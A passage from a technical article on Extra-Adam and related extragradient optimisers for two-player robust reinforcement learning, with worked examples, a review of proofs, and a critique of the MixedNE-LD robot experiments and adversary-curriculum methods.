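1. Compute g = F(z) on a minibatch, a small random sample of the data.
2. Update m and v with g, add 1 to n, and compute m̂ and v̂.
3. Save z and take the trial step z̃ = z − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).
4. Compute g̃ = F(z̃) on a new minibatch.
5. Update the same m and v with g̃, add 1 to n again, and recompute m̂ and v̂.
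6. Step from the saved point, z_new = z − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε), using the values from line 5.

The last two lines are easy to get wrong. The final step starts from z, not z̃, but its averages include both gradients. Berard's *Source code for cooper.optim.extra_optimizers*, a lightly edited copy of the code released with the method, implements this by calling the same routine in the trial and final steps. The routine updates the averages on each call, and the final step adds the result to the saved weights.

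Because the averages change twice per update, old gradients also lose weight faster. At β₁ = 0.9, a gradient keeps 81% of its weight in m from one update to the next, compared with 90% in ordinary Adam.

### One step by hand

Consider J = θω with exact gradients, starting from (1, 1), with η = 0.1, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.9. The first gradient is F = (−1, 1). After the correction for starting at zero, m̂ = (−1, 1) and v̂ = (1, 1), so the trial point is (1.1, 0.9). The gradient there is (−0.9, 1.1), and the averages become

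m̂ = (−0.933, 1.067), √v̂ = (0.949, 1.054).

The final step therefore gives θ = 1 + 0.1 × 0.933/0.949 ≈ 1.098 and ω = 1 − 0.1 × 1.067/1.054 ≈ 0.899.

| Update | θ | ω | Squared distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Simultaneous GDA or Adam | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.020 |
| Extra-Adam | 1.098 | 0.899 | 2.014 |
| Plain extragradient | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.980 |

Plain extragradient moves inward because its final point is 0.01 below the trial point in both coordinates. In Extra-Adam this correction is only 0.0016 for θ and 0.0012 for ω, and the players end up slightly farther out than they started.

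Momentum removes a third of the correction by mixing the first gradient into the second. Adam's scaling then removes most of the rest. The agent's gradient fell from 1 to 0.9 in size, which alone would shorten its step, but √v̂ also fell, and dividing by a smaller number lengthens the step. The adversary's gradient and √v̂ both grew, so the scaling counteracted that change too.

The first step is not typical of the long run because v̂ contains almost no history. Once the averages hold many similar gradients, the correction is about β₂ − β₁ times as large as it would be without averaging. That is 40% with these settings and about 10% with Adam's usual ones.

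### How much momentum the trial step can tolerate

We can get some idea of the long run by assuming that v̂ has settled at roughly the same value for both players. Extra-Adam then behaves like extragradient with momentum and a fixed step h = η/√v̂. On J = θω, if h is small, each update multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by about

1 + h²(β₁² + 2β₁ − 1)/(1 − β₁²).

| β₁ | Simultaneous Adam | Extra-Adam |
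|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + h² | 1 − h² |
| 0.3 | 1 + 1.9h² | 1 − 0.34h² |
| 0.5 | 1 + 3h² | 1 + 0.33h² |
| 0.9 | 1 + 19h² | 1 + 8.5h² |

Under this assumption, the trial step makes the players converge only if β₁ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Above that, it only slows the divergence. The column for simultaneous Adam is consistent with Feng and colleagues' proof that Adam diverges on every bilinear game, but they did not analyse Extra-Adam.

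The assumption fails close to the saddle point because the gradients shrink there, which shrinks v̂ and makes h grow. With a fixed η, the players may hover around the solution at a distance comparable to η, and lowering the learning rate late in training should bring them closer. A game with curvature can also tolerate more momentum than this one.

### Other ways to combine the two methods

Extra-Adam needs two gradients per update. Gidel and colleagues also give a version that extrapolates from the past and computes only one. It replaces the gradient in line 1 with the one saved from line 4 of the previous update. The saved gradient therefore enters m and v twice, once in the previous update and once before the new trial step. At β₁ = 0.5, it makes up 75% of m when the players take that trial step.

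Optimistic Adam, which Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2017, also computes one gradient per update but adds it to the averages only once. If u is Adam's scaled step m̂/(√v̂ + ε), the update is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 2ηuₜ + ηuₜ₋₁.

The past-gradient version reuses only the previous gradient and computes a new step u from it, so the two methods differ even without constraints on the weights. They would produce the same sequence of trial points if the past-gradient version reused the whole previous u.

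The names vary across papers. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* uses "optimistic Adam" for an algorithm that computes two gradients per update and keeps a separate pair of averages for each. In its image-generation experiments, this was more efficient than sharing one pair. In the worked example, however, separate averages would remove the correction on the first update. The second pair would contain only g̃, and dividing g̃ by its own size leaves only its sign, so the players would land on (1.1, 0.9), as with ordinary Adam.

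### What later proofs cover

Gidel and colleagues say their interest in Extra-Adam is practical and give no convergence proof. Beznosikov, Alanov and colleagues (2022), in *On Scaled Methods for Saddle Point Problems*, prove convergence for a simpler related method that has no momentum and computes the scaling once per update, using it for both steps. On the worked example this scaling is 1, so the first update matches plain extragradient's.

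Sharing the scaling makes the proof easier. If the scaling changes slowly, the method is close to plain extragradient in stretched coordinates, and stretching the coordinates of a monotone game leaves it monotone. The theorems therefore need β₂ to be close to 1, which keeps the scaling from changing quickly. They cover strongly monotone games, monotone games (for the average of the trial points) and games that satisfy the Minty condition. In the Minty case, noise leaves an error that more updates do not remove, so the minibatches must grow as the target error shrinks.

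The permitted step sizes are very small. If the scaling never falls below a floor e, the step size η can be at most e/(4L), where L bounds how quickly the gradients change. With e = 10⁻⁸ and L = 1, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, whereas a typical learning rate for a policy is 10⁻⁴. Raising the floor would allow larger steps but make the method less adaptive. The proof for Adam's scaling also assumes the gradients are bounded.

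*On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms* (Dou and Li, 2021) gives a convergence rate for a method that keeps the momentum. The method combines extragradient with AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that scales by the largest v so far, so the scaling never shrinks. Without that rule, the method would be Adam with an extragradient step. The rule may matter, because Dou and Li note that Adam can fail to converge even in convex minimisation. Berard's code includes an AMSGrad option, so the rule's effect is easy to test.

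Beznosikov and colleagues also list a 2019 paper in which Liu and others analyze an optimistic version of AdaGrad, an older adaptive method. None of these theorems covers Extra-Adam exactly as Gidel and colleagues published it.

### The image-generation results

The original evidence for Extra-Adam comes from image generation rather than control. Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ran each method five times for 500,000 generator updates. The inception score uses a trained image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the generated images are, and higher is better. The table shows each method's best score for two models. The scores in the last column are for a generator that uses the average of its weights over training.

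| Method | DCGAN | ResNet | ResNet, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 6.05 ± 0.12 | 7.51 ± 0.17 | 7.68 ± 0.43 |
| Alternating Adam, 5 discriminator updates per generator update | 5.45 ± 0.08 | 7.57 ± 0.02 | 8.01 ± 0.05 |
| Extra-Adam | 6.38 ± 0.09 | 7.90 ± 0.11 | 8.47 ± 0.10 |
| Extra-Adam, past gradient | 5.98 ± 0.15 | 7.84 ± 0.06 | 8.01 ± 0.09 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 ± 0.10 | 7.98 ± 0.08 | 8.18 ± 0.09 |

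Extra-Adam beat simultaneous Adam on both models and was less sensitive to the learning rate, but it computed twice as many gradients per update. The past-gradient version, a fairer comparison in that respect, improved on simultaneous Adam only for the ResNet. The ResNet's loss includes a penalty that applies to only one player, so the game isn't exactly zero-sum.

All methods used β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.9. The calculation above predicts slow divergence on J = θω at that momentum, so the good scores suggest that these GANs did not behave like a purely bilinear game.

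When Beznosikov and colleagues compared the optimisers again on CIFAR-10, the advantage disappeared. Adam scored 8.05 ± 0.12 and Adam with an extra step 8.02 ± 0.05, averaged over five runs. With averaged weights, the scores were 8.77 and 8.72. They concluded that an extra step can help but is not an important part of the optimiser. Their ordinary Adam already scored much better than the one in the 2018 experiments, which may have left less room for the extra step to improve it. They also recorded the score at the end of training, not the best score during it.

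Ordinary Adam also produced better images with low momentum in the GAN experiments mentioned earlier, and Feng and colleagues found that a larger β₂ tended to help. These results and the calculation for J = θω make β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999 a reasonable first choice for a robust-control experiment.

### Where it goes in two-player DDPG

Kamalaruban and colleagues used Extra-Adam as one of the baselines in their robust-control experiments. Their pseudocode for two-player DDPG covers the optimiser in one line, which refers the reader to the algorithm by Gidel and colleagues. Written out in full for NR-MDP, one update could look like this:

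1. Draw 128 stored steps (s, ā, r, s′) from the replay buffer.
2. Update the critic once with ordinary Adam.
3. Keep the critic fixed, compute the gradients of both policies, and take a trial step with both.
4. For each sampled state, compute the new mixture (1 − δ)μ_θ̃(s) + δν_ω̃(s) from the trial policies, and compute both policy gradients there.
5. Update both policies from their saved weights.
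6. Move the slowly updated copies of the critic and both policies towards the new weights.

Parts of this procedure come directly from the papers, and others are the implementer's choice.

| Question | What the papers specify | What the implementer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks take a trial step? | both policies, while the critic uses ordinary Adam | whether to give the critic one too |
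| When does the critic change? | once, before the policy gradients | whether to change it again after the trial step |
| Is the second minibatch new? | yes in Gidel and colleagues, but Kamalaruban and colleagues draw only one per update | which rule to follow |
| When do the slow copies change? | once, after the final policy update | nothing |
| Which gradient drives the trial step? | a current or a past one | which version to use |
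| What are β₁ and β₂? | 0.5 and 0.9 for images, and no values in the list of DDPG settings | the values for robot policies |

Both players must take their trial steps before either computes its second gradient. If the agent finishes its update while the adversary stays still, the agent's second gradient doesn't account for the adversary's next move. On J = θω, the agent's gradient is ω, so its trial step in θ would not change that gradient.

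Berard's code writes the trial weights directly into the networks, so the simulator should not collect data until the final step is complete. The program also has to clear the first gradients before computing the second ones, because PyTorch otherwise adds them together. Also updating the slow copies after the trial step would mix trial weights into the critic's targets and cut the copies' lag from about 1,000 updates to about 500.

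The placement of ε can also affect comparisons between optimisers. Berard's code adds it after the square root, whereas the RMSProp baseline of Kamalaruban and colleagues adds it before. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the smallest possible divisor is 10⁻⁸ in Berard's code and 10⁻⁴ in the baseline. This difference matters most for the adversary, whose raw gradient is multiplied by δ and can be very small.

The second gradient can use a new minibatch or reuse the first. A trial step of 10⁻⁴ per weight may barely change the gradient, so gradients from two different minibatches can differ more because of sampling noise than because of the opponent's move. Reusing the minibatch removes that noise from the comparison, but it biases the second gradient, because the trial point depends on the same sample. Both options are easy to try with a replay buffer.

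### What a fixed critic leaves out

Keeping the critic fixed is simple, but it can remove the interaction that the trial step is supposed to anticipate. Consider one state in NR-MDP and let q be the critic's slope ∇ā Q. A plain gradient step changes the agent's command by η(1 − δ)q and the adversary's by −ηδq, so the executed action changes by

η[(1 − δ)² − δ²]q = η(1 − 2δ)q.

The players' combined updates climb the critic's estimate, at 80% of the normal speed when δ = 0.1. There is no rotation for Extra-Adam's trial step to correct.

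In PR-MDP with a fixed critic, each player's gradient depends only on its own action, so the opponent's trial step doesn't affect it. If the adversary instead applies forces, the critic Q(s, a, b) can contain terms like ab, which produce rotation.

Rotation can still occur in NR-MDP with a fixed critic, because each policy shares weights across many states. Suppose raising θ raises the agent's command in two states, while raising ω raises the adversary's command in the first state and lowers it in the second. If the critic curves upward in the first state and downward by the same amount in the second, each player's own curvature cancels and only the interaction between θ and ω remains, as in J = θω.

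As with plain extragradient, a fixed critic misses the effect of the opponent's new policy on later time steps. Giving the critic a trial step too can include some of this effect, with targets computed from the trial policies rather than their slowly updated copies, which would barely have moved. This requires an extra critic update every time, and one small step may capture only a little of the change in value.

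## What happened when Extra-Adam was tried on robust control

The most substantial test of Extra-Adam in robust control comes from Kamalaruban and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their own method, MixedNE-LD, which adds noise to the players' weights to look for mixed strategies. They trained simulated robots in the NR-MDP game with GDA, Extra-Adam and MixedNE-LD, and report that MixedNE-LD was more robust than the other two. Their results are much weaker evidence on whether Extra-Adam improves on GDA.

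### Adding noise to look for a mixed strategy

MixedNE-LD starts from the mixed version of the game,

max over p, min over q, of E[ J(θ, ω) ],

where the agent draws θ from the distribution p and the adversary draws ω from q. This objective is linear in p and linear in q, so hills and valleys in J no longer create false solutions. The difficulty is that p is a distribution over thousands of weights, which no program can store exactly.

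Langevin dynamics gets around this by sampling. To climb a function g, it takes ordinary gradient steps and adds random noise to each:

z ← z + η∇g(z) + √(2ηε) ξ,

where ξ is a standard normal vector and ε is a temperature. With small steps, the points it visits eventually follow a distribution proportional to exp(g(z)/ε). High points of g are the most likely, and a higher temperature spreads the points out more.

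Kamalaruban and colleagues took the two-player version from 2019 work by Hsieh, Liu and Cevher on image generators. One outer update goes as follows:

1. Copy θ and ω, and start a running average for each player.
2. Take K noisy gradient steps on each copy, with the opponent frozen at its weights from the start of the update.
3. After each of these steps, move the running average most of the way to the new copy.
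4. Move θ and ω most of the way to their running averages.

MixedNE-LD uses a running average in place of the whole distribution. This keeps the computation manageable, but it can lose the benefit of a mixed strategy. In the one-step game J = (θ − ω)² from the first section, the agent's best strategy is a coin toss between −1 and 1, but the mean of that distribution is θ = 0, which guarantees a payoff of only 0. MixedNE-LD also returns a single set of weights for each player, so the robot is tested with a pure strategy.

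### A game where gradient steps stop in the wrong place

To show why noise might help, Kamalaruban and colleagues use a game with two numbers,

J = θ²ω² − θω,

with both players limited to [−2, 2]. The saddle point is (0, 0). J depends only on the product θω, and its lowest value anywhere is −1/4, at θω = 1/2. The gradients are

∇θ J = ω(2θω − 1), ∇ω J = θ(2θω − 1),

so they vanish along the whole curve θω = 1/2 as well as at (0, 0). On that curve the adversary has the best response it could hope for and the agent is at its own worst point. Any change in θ would raise the return.

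With very small steps, GDA follows the continuous flow in which θ changes at the rate ∇θ J and ω at the rate −∇ω J. Along this flow,

d(θ² + ω²)/dt = 2θω(2θω − 1) − 2θω(2θω − 1) = 0.

The players therefore stay at a constant distance r from the equilibrium and can only move around a circle. If φ is their angle on the circle, then 2θω = r² sin 2φ, and the angle changes at the rate

dφ/dt = 1 − r² sin 2φ.

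When r is below 1, this rate is always positive and the players orbit (0, 0) forever. When r is above 1, the rate reaches zero somewhere on the circle, and the players stop there. For example, players that start at (1.2, 0) end at about (1.11, 0.45), where the agent earns −1/4, although it could have guaranteed itself 0 by choosing θ = 0.

According to the paper's theorem, the flow gets trapped, converging to the curve, if it starts with θω above 1/2. This is true because any such start has r above 1. Many other starts also get trapped, including (1.2, 0), where θω is 0. After the theorem, Kamalaruban and colleagues write that the continuous dynamics either get trapped or "converge to NE", meaning the Nash equilibrium at (0, 0). This is wrong about the starts that don't get trapped, because the conserved distance in their proof shows that the flow converges to (0, 0) only if it starts there.

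In their simulations, extragradient did better than GDA when it started close to the equilibrium. That has to come from the finite size of its steps, because both methods have the same continuous flow. *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the first correction for a step size η. If v = −F is the direction of the flow, the methods behave like

dz/dt = v + α(∇v)v,

with α = −η/2 for simultaneous GDA and α = η/2 for extragradient. For this game, the correction gives

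d(r²)/dt = ±η(1 − 2θω)² r²,

with a plus for GDA and a minus for extragradient. The correction vanishes as η goes to zero, as one can see by shrinking the steps while keeping η times the number of updates fixed. For a start close to (0, 0), extragradient gives the following.

| Step size | Updates | Distance left, as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | 0.55 |
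| 0.001 | 120,000 | 0.94 |
| Continuous flow | – | 1 |

The simulations used a step size of 0.1 and ran for about 1,200 updates from the nearby start, which is enough for extragradient to converge. Because its steps are finite, extragradient can also converge from some starts where the flow would get stuck. From (0, 1.05), the inward drift brings the players inside the circle r = 1 before they reach the curve, and they then spiral in to the equilibrium. Players that start much further out still get stuck.

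Simultaneous GDA drifts the opposite way. A run that starts at distance 0.5 spirals outward and, with a step size of 0.1, gets stuck on the curve within a few hundred updates. GDA is milder in the simulations because the adversary responds to the agent's new θ. These alternating steps neither converge nor diverge on J = θω, which this game resembles near (0, 0) except for a sign. In the robot experiments, both players moved simultaneously.

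Kamalaruban and colleagues also study the game with the sign of J reversed. In that version, the adversary gets stuck at its worst point instead of the agent, which could mislead an engineer more. At (0.5, 1), for example, the agent earns 1/4, the highest return in the game, and gradient steps move neither player. If the adversary switched to ω = −2, the agent would earn −2.

A second theorem considers adaptive steps in which each player divides its gradient by its own exact second derivative. The product θω then never changes, so the players can't reach (0, 0) unless the product starts at 0. The paper treats this as evidence that better step sizes would not help. But Adam scales its steps by the size of recent gradients, not by second derivatives, so the theorem doesn't cover Extra-Adam.

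### What the noise does in this game

The theorem for MixedNE-LD starts the players on the curve, at a point where plain gradient steps would never move. After two noisy steps at temperature 1,

E[θω] = 1/2 − 4η²(ηr² + 14η²),

where r is the starting distance. The expected product falls slightly below 1/2, and Kamalaruban and colleagues describe this as decreasing the distance to the equilibrium in expectation.

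The product is not a distance, though. The point (−2, 2) has a product of −4 and is as far from (0, 0) as the players can go. The gradient parts of the two steps can never reduce r², and the noise adds 4η to its expected value at each step, so without the limits on θ and ω

E[r² after two steps] ≥ r² + 8η.

With η = 0.1 and a start at (0.71, 0.71), the expected product falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the expected squared distance rises from 1 to about 1.82. So the theorem shows that noise moves the players off the curve on average, but not that it moves them towards the solution.

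In the simulations, MixedNE-LD escaped and approached the equilibrium. It used much weaker noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045 per step, and 50 inner steps per update. The inner steps probably matter as much as the noise. On the curve, the agent sits at the bottom of a valley in J. While the adversary is held fixed, a small perturbation lets the agent climb out, and at (0.71, 0.71) fifty steps of size 0.1 magnify that perturbation more than a hundredfold. Under GDA, the adversary can respond at every step and undo the agent's progress. The plots compare the methods by outer updates, so in the 100 updates shown for the distant start, MixedNE-LD took 5,000 gradient steps per player and GDA took 100.

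According to the published meta-review, the NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues still disagreed about whether the effect in the small game also explains the gains in the larger robot experiments.

### The robot experiments

The main experiments used the two-player DDPG described earlier, with δ = 0.1, on eight MuJoCo tasks: Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Reacher (an arm that reaches for a target), Humanoid and InvertedPendulum. Each policy trained for 500,000 simulator steps at the standard masses, with five random seeds per method. The actor and critic networks each had two hidden layers of 64 units.

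For testing, Kamalaruban and colleagues switched off the exploration noise and multiplied the robot's mass by factors between 0.5 and 2. They tested each policy with and without disturbances to its actions, and also with changed friction. Some of these tests go well beyond what the adversary could imitate. For example, the adversary would need δ = 0.25 to imitate a doubling of the pendulum's mass.

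Kamalaruban and colleagues report that MixedNE-LD outperformed both baselines when masses changed. They highlight its results on InvertedPendulum, a task they describe as a failure case for the original NR-MDP method. However, one reviewer of the paper asked why MixedNE-LD seemed to do worse in some experiments.

The DDPG policies were also weak. In the first version of the paper, the plotted returns for changed masses peak at about 900 on Hopper and Walker2d and 600 on Ant. In the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d, a robot gets one point per time step for staying upright, so standing still for a full 1,000-step run would earn about 1,000. Pinto and colleagues reported returns of more than 3,500 on Hopper and 5,400 on Walker2d with TRPO. When policies are this weak, a method may do better because it learns the basic task faster, rather than because it is more robust.

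The repeats with TD3 are more informative because TD3 produced much higher returns. Several reviewers noted that MixedNE-LD's advantage was considerably smaller with TD3 than with DDPG and wanted the TD3 results in the main text.

The third set of experiments used a plain policy gradient on a toy problem. The state is a number between −10 and 10, the agent moves it by up to 1 per step, and the reward is a wavy function of position,

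sin(√1.7 · s) + cos(√0.3 · s) + 3.

With probability ρ, the simulator replaces the agent's move with a random one. Agents trained at ρ = 0.2 were tested at values from 0 to 0.4. MixedNE-LD again did better than GDA and Extra-Adam, but the noise in its updates can hardly be the reason. Its two-player version did best with a noise scale of 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of 10⁻³. For a gradient of size 1, the random part of each step is then more than 2,000 times smaller than the gradient part. The baselines' best learning rate was ten times lower, so the methods differed in learning rate as well as in their update rules.

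### Extra-Adam against GDA

Kamalaruban and colleagues present the returns as curves and heat maps, without a table of values. They compare MixedNE-LD with the two baselines, but not the baselines with each other. Even with exact numbers, the baselines would be hard to compare using only five seeds. The difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of 0.63 times the standard deviation between seeds, so only a gap well above one standard deviation would be convincing.

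The two baselines, GDA and Extra-Adam, differ in their optimiser as well as in the trial step. GDA used RMSProp, which has no momentum, while Extra-Adam uses Adam's momentum as well as its scaling. If Extra-Adam did better on a task, either the trial step or the change of optimiser could be responsible. If it did worse, momentum could have cancelled a benefit from the trial step. A baseline with ordinary Adam would have separated these effects.

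Exploration noise also differed. Kamalaruban and colleagues added noise to the actions during training and chose the best of six levels for each method and task.

| Task | GDA | Extra-Adam | MixedNE-LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ant | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Swimmer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reacher | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
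| Humanoid | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The chosen noise levels follow no obvious pattern. On Ant, GDA's best noise level was 40 times Extra-Adam's, while on Walker2d GDA did best with no noise and Extra-Adam with a lot. The optimisers may need different amounts of exploration, but the choices may also reflect luck with a few seeds.

NR-MDP with a fixed critic was probably a poor setting for finding a benefit from Extra-Adam, because it gives the trial step little rotation to correct. So a null result here would be weak evidence about whether Extra-Adam helps against force adversaries.

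Extra-Adam's second gradient required no extra simulation in these experiments. The comparison can have a different result when computing gradients takes up most of the computation. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) compared Extra-Adam with Adam on a small image generator, using three seeds, and found Extra-Adam slower when each of its updates was counted as two.

### How even the comparison with MixedNE-LD was

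The three methods used the same amount of simulation but very different amounts of computation. MixedNE-LD's number of inner steps grew during training according to

K = min{15, ⌊(1 + 10⁻⁵)ᵗ⌋},

where t counts outer updates. If there is one outer update per simulator step, K rises to 2 after about 69,000 updates and reaches its limit of 15 after about 271,000. Every inner step draws a new minibatch and updates the critic as well as both policies.

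| Over 500,000 simulator steps | GDA | Extra-Adam | MixedNE-LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients computed per player | 0.5 million | 1 million | 4.7 million |
| Critic updates | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Exploration settings tried per task | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The extra critic updates could matter a lot, because a lagging critic misleads both players. In MixedNE-LD, the critic and the slowly updated target networks get up to 15 times as many updates to catch up with each policy change. The experiments don't include GDA with the same number of critic updates, which might have closed part of the gap or might have overfitted to its stored data.

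MixedNE-LD also had more settings to choose from, because Kamalaruban and colleagues tuned its noise on the weights (four levels) together with the noise on the actions (six levels). Even if the settings made no difference, the best of 24 averages would exceed the best of 6 by about 0.7 standard errors on average. This assumes they chose the settings using the runs they reported. If they used separate runs, the advantage from luck would disappear, although a finer search could still find a better setting.

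The schedule for the noise raises a further question about what made the method work. Its scale is

σₜ = σ₀(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁵)ᵗ,

so it halves about every 14,000 updates. Again assuming one outer update per simulator step, the noise has fallen to 3% of its starting level by the time K reaches 2, and to about a millionth by the time K reaches 15. For most of training, then, MixedNE-LD is a nearly noise-free method that takes several gradient steps against a frozen opponent and averages the results. On Swimmer, the noise was tiny from the beginning, since the best σ₀ there was 10⁻⁵, a thousand times smaller than on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

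Kamalaruban and colleagues varied the number of inner steps (1, 2 or 5) and the averaging weight (0.5, 0.9 or 1) on HalfCheetah. These tests help with tuning, but they don't separate the effect of noise from that of additional critic updates. Running the same schedule with σ₀ = 0 would separate the two.

### Robustness without an adversary

The paper includes a simpler, one-player version of the method. Setting δ to 0 removes the adversary, and setting K to 1 makes the number of updates the same as for the baselines. This is essentially DDPG with noise added to the actor's weights. Kamalaruban and colleagues found that this version was comparable to or better than policies that the baseline optimisers had trained against an adversary. They recommend it in practice because it takes much less computation.

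This result weakens the case that the game produced the robustness. If noisy weights are enough to produce it, a better solution to the two-player game may not be the main reason MixedNE-LD did well. The one-player version's advantage over the baselines may also be partly due to tuning, because it still had the larger set of 24 noise settings.

There is a plausible reason for noise to help. In the one-player case, the method approximately maximises

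E[J(θ)] + λH(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the distribution over weights. The solution is proportional to exp(J(θ)/λ), which favours wide regions of good weights over narrow ones. Suppose one peak of J has a height of 10 and a width of 0.01, and another has a height of 9 and a width of 1. With λ = 1, the distribution puts about 97% of its probability on the lower, wider peak. A policy from a wide peak keeps most of its return when its weights change slightly. It may also cope better when the physics changes, although nothing in the paper proves this second step.

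Noise could also help simply by making the agent try more varied behaviour early in training. One reviewer objected that exploring different weights is not equivalent to the exploration reinforcement learning needs, which is mainly about reaching different states. To distinguish these explanations, the meta-reviewer asked for comparisons with ordinary random policies, such as SAC's, and with methods that explore by adding noise to weights.

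*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) studies agents that are rewarded for keeping their actions random, as in SAC, and compares their policies with NR-MDP and PR-MDP. In its experiments, policies trained without an adversary coped with random pushes, new obstacles and changed goals. Its theory also covers some adversarial changes to the dynamics, and the size of the entropy bonus determines how large a set of changes the policy can handle. Since random behaviour in training can provide some robustness by itself, a study of a two-player optimiser should include a one-player baseline with the same amount of randomness.

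### What later studies compared

Later papers on robust control mention extragradient more often than they test it. Reddi and colleagues list extragradient, citing Cen and colleagues, and Langevin noise as attempts to stop RARL from settling on poor solutions. For their experiments, they chose MixedNE-LD and a method that gradually strengthens the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* also names extragradient and Langevin noise as ways to improve the optimisation. Its own method keeps SAC and changes the adversary's reward and the critics' loss, but not how either player's parameters are updated.

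There appear to be no further published tests of extragradient or optimistic updates on neural-network policies for robust control between 2021 and 2026. The closest results are on much smaller problems. Daskalakis and colleagues studied one-state games, and Yu and colleagues compared competitive mirror descent with GDA on a double integrator.

A small new experiment could usefully compare ordinary Adam, Extra-Adam and the version that reuses past gradients, all with the same momentum, critic updates and number of tuning trials. Running each method with 20 seeds, both with and without an adversary, would take 120 training runs per task. Twenty seeds would give half the standard error of the 2020 comparison. At least one task should have an adversary that applies forces, so that each player's gradient depends on the other's action even when the critic is fixed.

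## Restraining the adversary when training collapses

An adversary can topple a robot with one well-aimed push, but walking takes many coordinated steps, so the adversary often learns its task long before the agent does. The agent then falls at the start of every run and collects almost no data about how to walk.

A better update rule does not cure this. Suppose v is the agent's skill, w is the adversary's, and the agent succeeds with probability

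p = 1/(1 + e^(−(v − w))).

If J = p, both players' gradients have size p(1 − p). With equal learning rates, v and w rise together and v − w never changes. An extragradient trial step doesn't change v − w either, so the update is the same. If the adversary learns faster, the agent falls further behind. At v − w = −6, the agent succeeds about once in 400 runs, and 95% of batches of 20 runs contain only failures. All returns in such a batch are equal, so subtracting their average makes both players' gradient estimates zero, and neither v nor w changes.

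The earlier convergence results that favour a faster adversary avoid this problem by assuming exact gradients or an enormous number of runs.

### How a collapse shows

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car to merge from a ramp onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 iterations of zero-sum training, the adversary had learned to block the lane, and the agent's return fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there. They measured these returns with the adversary switched off, so the results show that the agent had not learned to merge at all, which a low return against the adversary would not have been enough to show.

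The states the agent visits give a second sign. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, which proposes a method called RACER, plots 50,000 randomly chosen training steps of a two-legged runner by torso height, uprightness and forward speed. Under ordinary adversarial training, the points scatter towards a low, tilted torso and almost no speed, whereas with RACER they cluster around stable running. An engineer can make the same plot from stored data.

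Tasks with sparse rewards are especially vulnerable. Reddi and colleagues found that RARL and MixedNE-LD did notably badly on a sparse-reward version of cart-pole swing-up, where the adversary could easily keep the agent from ever earning a reward.

An adversary can also do harm without stopping the agent from learning. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports that some agents got stuck after early failures and others became too cautious. In a third group, the adversary always pushed at full strength, and the agent overfitted to that one predictable disturbance.

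### Raising the strength gradually

The simplest remedy is to start with a weak adversary. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT), which Sheng and others proposed in 2022, raises the adversary's maximum force on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent is keeping up. In the version that Reddi and colleagues tested, this limit was zero for the first 40 of 200 iterations, then rose linearly to full strength at iteration 160.

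*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compared two schedules for the probability of a perturbation, one that increased linearly and one that depended on the agent's performance. The linear schedule made the agent worse under normal conditions, because perturbed data came to dominate its training. The performance-based schedule reduced this decline and kept the agent robust.

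Each increase in the adversary's strength also leaves the critic out of date. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), which is about keeping drones apart, raises the strength in equal steps. At each step, it adjusts the critic so that the distribution of its prediction errors resembles that of the previous, easier stage. This addresses the outdated critic directly, but the critic can match the earlier distribution and still be wrong about particular states.

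Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, adjust the adversary's weight δ in NR-MDP at every step. Their method, A2P, measures the distance d between the agent's command and the adversary's and compares it with a moving average d̄:

δ ← δ + c · sign(d̄ − d) · σ(|d̄ − d|).

Here c is a learning rate and σ is a positive function, probably the logistic one. According to the paper's text, the method weakens the attack when the two commands are close, but in the formula, close commands make d̄ − d positive, which strengthens the attack.

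One of the paper's tests suggests that the code follows the formula rather than the rule in the text. The test varied how much weight the moving average gives to its old value. At a weight of 1, the average stays at its starting value of 0, so the formula lowers δ at every step and soon switches the adversary off, whereas the rule in the text would give the adversary full control. The Hopper agent trained at this setting scored 2972, close to the best score of 3043, which would be unlikely if the adversary had been in full control. The small gap also suggests that the adversary contributed little to these scores.

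The main experiments are more favourable to A2P. With five seeds per task, its training returns were close to those of plain SAC on most of the four MuJoCo tasks. It then did better than both SAC and a fixed δ across 121 combinations of mass and friction, and it also beat a version that chose δ at random. However, the distance between two commands is an indirect measure of whether the agent is coping, and the formula does not use the return.

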